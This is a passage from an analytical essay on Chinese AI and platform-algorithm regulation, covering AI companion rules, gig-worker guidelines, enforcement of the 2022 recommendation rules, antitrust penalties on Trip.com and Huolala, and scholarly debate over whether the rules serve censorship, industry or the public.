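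The rules still impose political control. The first item on the list of forbidden content is political, training data must conform to core socialist values, and Latham & Watkins point out that companion services must also follow the earlier AI regulations. The protections also intrude on privacy, because a company can only notice despair by monitoring intimate conversations. Under the rules, though, it generally can't give chat records to third parties without the user's consent, and it needs separate consent to train a model on sensitive personal information from the chats.

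The companion rules arrived alongside others with a similar focus. In April 2026, ten government departments published measures on the ethical review of AI, which require an additional expert review for certain high-risk work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, argue that these documents show regulators beginning to address what humanlike AI does to people's minds and relationships, as well as how an algorithm performs and whether its content is lawful.

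### The 2026 guidelines on gig work

Higher political authorities took up the couriers' cause in April 2026, when the general offices of the party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines on "new employment groups". These are mainly people who find work through internet platforms, such as couriers, ride-hailing drivers and online marketers. There are 84 million of them, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens protection of rights, interests in new occupations* (2026).

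Article 20 of the 2022 rules told platforms to improve their algorithms but gave workers no part in this. The Chinese text of the guidelines calls for workers to have the right to know the algorithm's rules, to take part in making them and to choose among them. Under the guidelines, platforms should also audit their algorithms regularly and listen to trade unions and workers' representatives when deciding how to distribute orders, set rates and estimate delivery times. This is much more specific than article 20, but it has less legal force. The clause instructs officials to "urge" platforms to act, so a courier would find it hard to rely on in a dispute.

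The guidelines also have an openly political purpose. The aims in their opening paragraphs, as translated by the newsletter Sinocism (2026), include guiding these workers to "listen to and follow the Party" and strengthening the foundations of its long-term rule. Party organisations are to reach all of these groups by 2027. The section on ideological work comes before the one on workers' rights, and under a later clause officials are to encourage "rational" expression online. Human Rights Watch's *Gig Workers in China Need More Than Promises* (2026) objects that the promises will mean little while workers cannot form independent unions.

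The party wants couriers to be loyal and evidently expects fairer deadlines to help. That motive is political, but the rule is still a labour protection and not censorship, because a courier who gets ten more minutes benefits whatever the reason for the rule.

### The limit on catastrophic risk

China's binding rules contain little about the dangers that dominate much of the Western debate on AI safety, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or a system that escapes human control. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee and the country's cybersecurity emergency centre published in September 2025, does warn that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it discusses the loss of human control over advanced systems. But the framework is guidance, so companies are not legally required to follow it.

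None of the main binding instruments in force by December 2026 requires a developer to test a model for either danger. The national standard for chatbots lists 31 risks, but neither danger is a separate item. The AI companion rules have a clause on risks to national security, but it only triggers an assessment, whose named topics concern data, users and complaints. The ethics measures come closer, since an expert review could catch a dangerous project, but the high-risk work they single out is work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health. The comprehensive AI law that an official promised in November could add such a duty to test.

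## Whether the protections are enforced and whom they serve

Article 20 of the 2022 recommendation-algorithm rules helps couriers only if someone makes the delivery apps comply. Officials have put real pressure on the apps, but mostly through campaigns that end in company promises, and the large fines have come under other laws.

### The fines in the 2022 rules

Article 31 lets officials warn a company that breaches any of the articles it lists and order it to fix the problem. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend updates to its service and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, about $1,500 to $15,000. In DigiChina's translation, the listed articles include the ban on algorithms that cause addiction or overspending, and the duties to tell users how an algorithm works, let them switch recommendations off, and provide a complaints channel. They also include the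 registration requirement and the ban on manipulating trending lists.

The worker and price clauses are not on the list, and a second translation, by the technology policy database Digital Policy Alert, matches on this point. Article 32 leaves both to whatever penalties other laws provide. It treats the duties to uphold mainstream values and to fill front pages with approved material the same way, so the omission does not by itself show that officials never took the worker and price clauses seriously. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on those other laws. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), counts more than 30 sets of rules on online content since 2011, so officials who want to punish a platform for its front page have many to choose from.

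Guangdong has added a heavier penalty for price discrimination. A consumer regulation in force there since 1 October 2026 allows fines of one to ten times a seller's illegal gains, or up to 500,000 yuan if there were none (吴, 2026, *广东：“大数据杀熟”可处违法所得10倍罚款*). In serious cases, officials can revoke the business licence. But the ban applies only where the customer doesn't know about the different prices, so a platform may be able to avoid it by mentioning the practice in its terms of service.

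### What the delivery apps reported

Because the 2022 rules cover dispatch algorithms, Meituan and Ele.me had to describe theirs in the algorithm registry. According to Sheehan and Du, Meituan wrote in its public entry that its system calculates four possible delivery times and shows the longest on the order page. Ele.me wrote that it would not use the minimum delivery time and described how couriers could ask for more time in difficult conditions.

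These are the companies' own descriptions, and the longest of four estimates can still be too short. An employee of one of the two companies told Sheehan and Du that adjusting the delivery algorithms had become a top engineering priority. That is better evidence of a real change, but it comes from one unnamed person and doesn't show how much of the change was due to the rules rather than the public outcry or the 2021 guidelines on couriers' rights.

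### Campaigns and promises

On 24 November 2024, the CAC and the three other agencies that had signed the 2022 rules opened a campaign against abuses of platform algorithms. TechNode's *Chinese authorities issue notice to regulate online platform algorithms* (2024) lists "information cocoons", manipulated trending lists, harm to gig workers and algorithmic price discrimination among the targets. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced CAC special action of clear and bright governance* adds better services for children and the elderly as a goal, and gives 14 February 2025 as the closing date. China Daily reported that platforms had to disclose how they estimated couriers' delivery times and planned their routes, and deal promptly with appeals over delays caused by accidents or bad weather.

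In *Fortune*, Lim (2024) correctly reported that the campaign targeted social media echo chambers. The headline, *Beijing's internet censors have a new target*, did not mention that the same campaign also dealt with delivery times and prices.

Companies responded with a long list of changes. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, added a tool for users to assess their content preferences, according to *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms* (Dou, 2025). Meituan promised eight improvements and told the *Securities Times* that it would phase out deductions for late deliveries by the end of the year (*平台算法从“黑箱”走向透明*, 2025). If Meituan kept that promise, couriers lost one of their main reasons to run red lights. *Chinese regulator to escalate oversight of online recommendation algorithms* (MLex, 2025) reported that the CAC thought the campaign had achieved some results but that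 problems remained, including the poor quality of recommended content.

A second round focused on everyday services. Trivium China's *CAC unveils algorithm negative list for life services platforms* (2026) reported that on 3 February 2026 the CAC told food-delivery, ride-hailing and other platforms to trial a "negative list" for their algorithms. The agency said that by May, 14 platforms had made 63 improvements and 139 commitments. TechNode's *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules* (2026) reported that Meituan had announced 13 new measures, including changes to its overtime and order-allocation rules, and that the travel site Qunar had set up a task force on price discrimination against regular customers.

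The number of commitments is weak evidence of their effect. MLex's *Meituan, Didi, Alibaba platforms revamp algorithms under CAC campaign* (2026) describes the process as an initial round of self-inspection and correction, so the companies checked themselves. Researchers could test the price clause independently by requesting the same hotel room at the same moment from accounts with different histories. To test the worker clause, they would need delivery deadlines, earnings and accident rates from before and after the changes. Neither the CAC's totals nor the companies' announcements include any of this evidence.

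On content, officials have sometimes been more direct. *Platforms punished for lack of oversight* (Luo and Li, 2025) reports that in September 2025 the CAC's Beijing office penalised Weibo and the video platform Kuaishou by name because celebrity gossip and trivia had filled their trending lists. The office issued warnings, set deadlines for changes and held staff responsible. Six months earlier, Weibo's chief executive had presented figures on the promotion of approved content at a CAC-hosted session whose title called on algorithms to uphold mainstream values. The number of topics hosted by media outlets in Weibo's top ten had risen by 90 percent in the second half of 2024, according to *今天，我们需要什么样的互联网算法* (Li, Lei and Zhou, 2025).

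In these cases, the CAC punished companies by name over gossip but answered complaints about wages and prices with commitments. This supports the critics' view of the CAC's priorities, but it doesn't settle how seriously the state as a whole takes wages and prices, because the market regulator also has powers over how companies treat workers and customers, and its penalties are far larger.

### The market regulator's cases

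In July 2026 the market regulator took 5.179 billion yuan (about $760 million) from Trip.com, the country's leading online travel company, made up of a 3.521 billion yuan fine and 1.658 billion in illegal gains. Xinhua's *Antitrust penalty on travel giant underscores China's push for healthier platform economy* (2026) reports that Trip.com had used its control over traffic, its platform rules and technical tools to make certain hotels sign exclusive agreements and offer it the lowest price on the internet. Some accounts link the penalty to algorithmic price discrimination, but the offence was this treatment of hotels. Although the regulator acted under the anti-monopoly law, the case shows the state punishing a company for using technology to squeeze other businesses, which is also the subject of article 15 of the 2022 rules.

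Three days later, Shanghai's consumer council said Trip.com still had to end its price discrimination against customers, and called on it to rebuild its pricing algorithm. Trip.com was one of the companies that had pledged new compliance measures to the CAC in May. The commentator 听风译码 (2026) complained in *携程认了51亿罚单，但杀熟的算法还在替你定价* that the company's 19 corrective measures after the penalty addressed price discrimination in a single phrase about using algorithms for good, with no plan for an outside audit.

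The same commentary cites a Fudan University survey in which more than 60 percent of users of online travel platforms suspected they had suffered such discrimination. Their suspicions are weak evidence of it, since room prices change constantly for ordinary reasons. The commentary's main example is also weak evidence. A traveller saw a room in Japan for 7,000 yuan on Trip.com's Chinese site and paid 4,000 at the hotel desk, which shows that the site's price was higher than the hotel's but not that the site would have charged another customer less.

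Truck drivers have gained more from official pressure. The market regulator announced that the freight platform Huolala had stopped using algorithms to push down haulage rates and had cut its average commission from about 11 percent to about 9 percent. The *Beijing News* (2026), in *市场监管总局“反内卷”半年报*, put the saving at more than 1.3 billion yuan a year and reported refunds of another 120 million yuan in unreasonable charges. These are official figures, but drivers can check a lower commission against their own earnings more easily than they can check a promise of transparency. This too was an antitrust case. The state does sometimes act on algorithms and pay, though not always through the AI rules.

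The courts have also given workers some protection. Yaqiu Wang's *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026) mentions a recent ruling that a company acted illegally when it dismissed an employee on the grounds that AI had taken his job. People in China widely discussed the case as an example of balancing innovation with labour protection. The ruling is consistent with the position of the labour mediation bodies, but a single ruling doesn't show how often workers win. Likewise, the deepfake guidelines that the Supreme People's Court issued in September 2026 set out how judges should assign liability but don't show what victims recover.

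### Keeping the peace

Even if all the protections worked, a critic could still say that their purpose was to keep the party in power. The clearest version of this argument is Sheehan and Du's description of a long-standing "playbook" for social problems, in which police arrest the people who organise while officials write policies to address whatever angered the public. The couriers' case fits this description, since police detained the strike organisers while the government issued the 2021 guidelines.

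That is a serious objection to how China treats workers, but it doesn't make a wage rule censorship. Bismarck's Germany banned socialist organisations in 1878 and introduced health insurance for workers in 1883, partly to draw them away from socialism. Few people would call the health insurance censorship, even though the same government censored socialist newspapers. If a political motive were enough, almost any popular policy of an authoritarian government would count as censorship.

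The motive affects how reliable the protection is, because a government that protects couriers to calm the public has less reason to act once the anger fades. Under article 30 of the 2022 rules, a courier who thinks an app has broken the rules can report it, and officials must deal with the report promptly. But a courier who organises a hundred colleagues to press the same complaint risks detention, so workers have little power to keep a rule enforced between government campaigns. Officials have returned to the subject repeatedly since 2021, however, which suggests more than a brief reaction to one magazine article.

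### Zhang's argument about industry

Zhang's 2024 paper argues that the generative AI measures and several local AI laws "offer little protective value to the Chinese public" and mainly signal to investors and companies that the government wants AI to grow. Zhang draws on the legal scholar Richard McAdams, who argued that laws can change behaviour by conveying information and helping people coordinate, as well as by threatening punishment. Chinese officials and courts follow the leadership's priorities closely, so a softened rule can signal that they should treat an industry leniently.

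The government also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, and Zhang thinks this weakens its commitment to regulating them strictly. It had further reason to be lenient in 2023, because the earlier crackdown on technology companies had wiped more than $1 trillion off their market value and youth unemployment passed 20 percent that June.

Zhang's main evidence is the revision of the generative AI measures between April and July 2023. Chen and Xu, in *State, Society, and Market*, take a more favourable view of Chinese regulation but point to another change in the same direction, on addiction. Besides exempting services not open to the public, officials made these changes:

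| Subject | April draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Companies had to ensure it | Companies must take appropriate measures |
| Model that produces illegal content | Company had to retrain it within three months | No three-month deadline |
| Profiling of users | Banned | Ban removed; limits remain on storing and sharing what users type |
| Addiction | Companies had to prevent it in all users | Companies must prevent it in minors |
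| Users who break the rules | Company had to suspend or end their service | Company may warn them or limit functions instead |
| Core socialist values | Required | Required |

Officials removed protections for ordinary users on profiling and addiction but kept the requirement on socialist values. This is the pattern Zhang describes as strict information control combined with friendly treatment of industry. But other changes in the table loosened information control too. A company that must guarantee accurate output, or retrain a model within three months of an illegal answer, has good reason to block anything doubtful, and officials relaxed both duties.

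Zhang's argument weakens the case that the generative AI measures are consumer protection, but it also counts against the claim that the rules are only about censorship, since supporting industry is another purpose. Still, Zhang regards fear of losing control over public discourse as the major reason China regulated AI so early.

The argument is weaker for the rules as a whole, because it rests largely on one national regulation and some local laws, and Zhang wrote before the labelling measures and the AI companion rules. The companion rules restore part of what officials removed in 2023 by banning designs meant to make users of any age dependent. This change is consistent with Zhang's prediction that the government will act decisively once a danger from AI becomes clear, because failing to do so would damage its legitimacy.

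### Who gets a say

Chen and Xu argue that the state, companies and society produce China's rules together, and they object to explaining every rule by the party's wish to survive. Their best example is the protection of children. They point out that the regime's survival doesn't depend on knowing how long a 12-year-old has been using a chatbot. China began to restrict children's time on online games in 2005 and later extended the approach to video apps and generative AI. Parents wanted stricter limits, and companies helped write the standards. In 2021 ByteDance limited verified users of Douyin under 14 to 40 minutes a day and shut them out between 10 pm and 6 am.

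Chen and Xu's case on online content gives less support to the argument that the rules go beyond censorship. In February 2024 a popular video blogger claimed to have found a Chinese pupil's lost homework in a Paris restaurant. Journalists and internet users discovered that the pupil didn't exist. Police punished the blogger for spreading rumours, and all the major platforms closed her accounts, which had earned an estimated 20 million yuan or more a year. Chen and Xu attribute the severity to advertisers' interests and the public's dislike of falsehood. They may well be right, but removing a person from every major platform over a made-up story is still censorship, even if the public approves.

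The paper discusses prices only briefly, and neither of its two cases concerns wages. It does acknowledge that Chinese social organisations work under significant state control, which makes it harder to tell how freely society contributes.

In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69 percent of respondents in China said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent in the United States. In an essay of June 2026, Wang warns against reading this as free consent, because censors have removed articles that criticised AI policy, including some that warned of falling quality in creative work. The state has also dismantled many of the independent groups that might turn private worries into public pressure. Wang finds little equivalent in China to the American parents who have sued chatbot companies over their children's suicides, or to the American labour groups that campaign against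 monitoring at work.

Wang accepts that people can complain about scams and lost jobs, and that the government can move quickly against chatbots that foster emotional dependence. Wang therefore disagrees with Chen and Xu less than their respective conclusions suggest. Parents can influence a rule about screen time because the party does not object to what they want. But when Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, warned that a proposed national internet identity system would extend state control, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her social media account.

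Censorship therefore affects even rules unrelated to content, because it helps determine which complaints can lead to a rule. Complaints about companies have a much better chance than complaints about the state. The 2022 rules reflect this difference. Their chapter on user rights binds companies, while officials must handle complaints and keep what they learn during inspections confidential.
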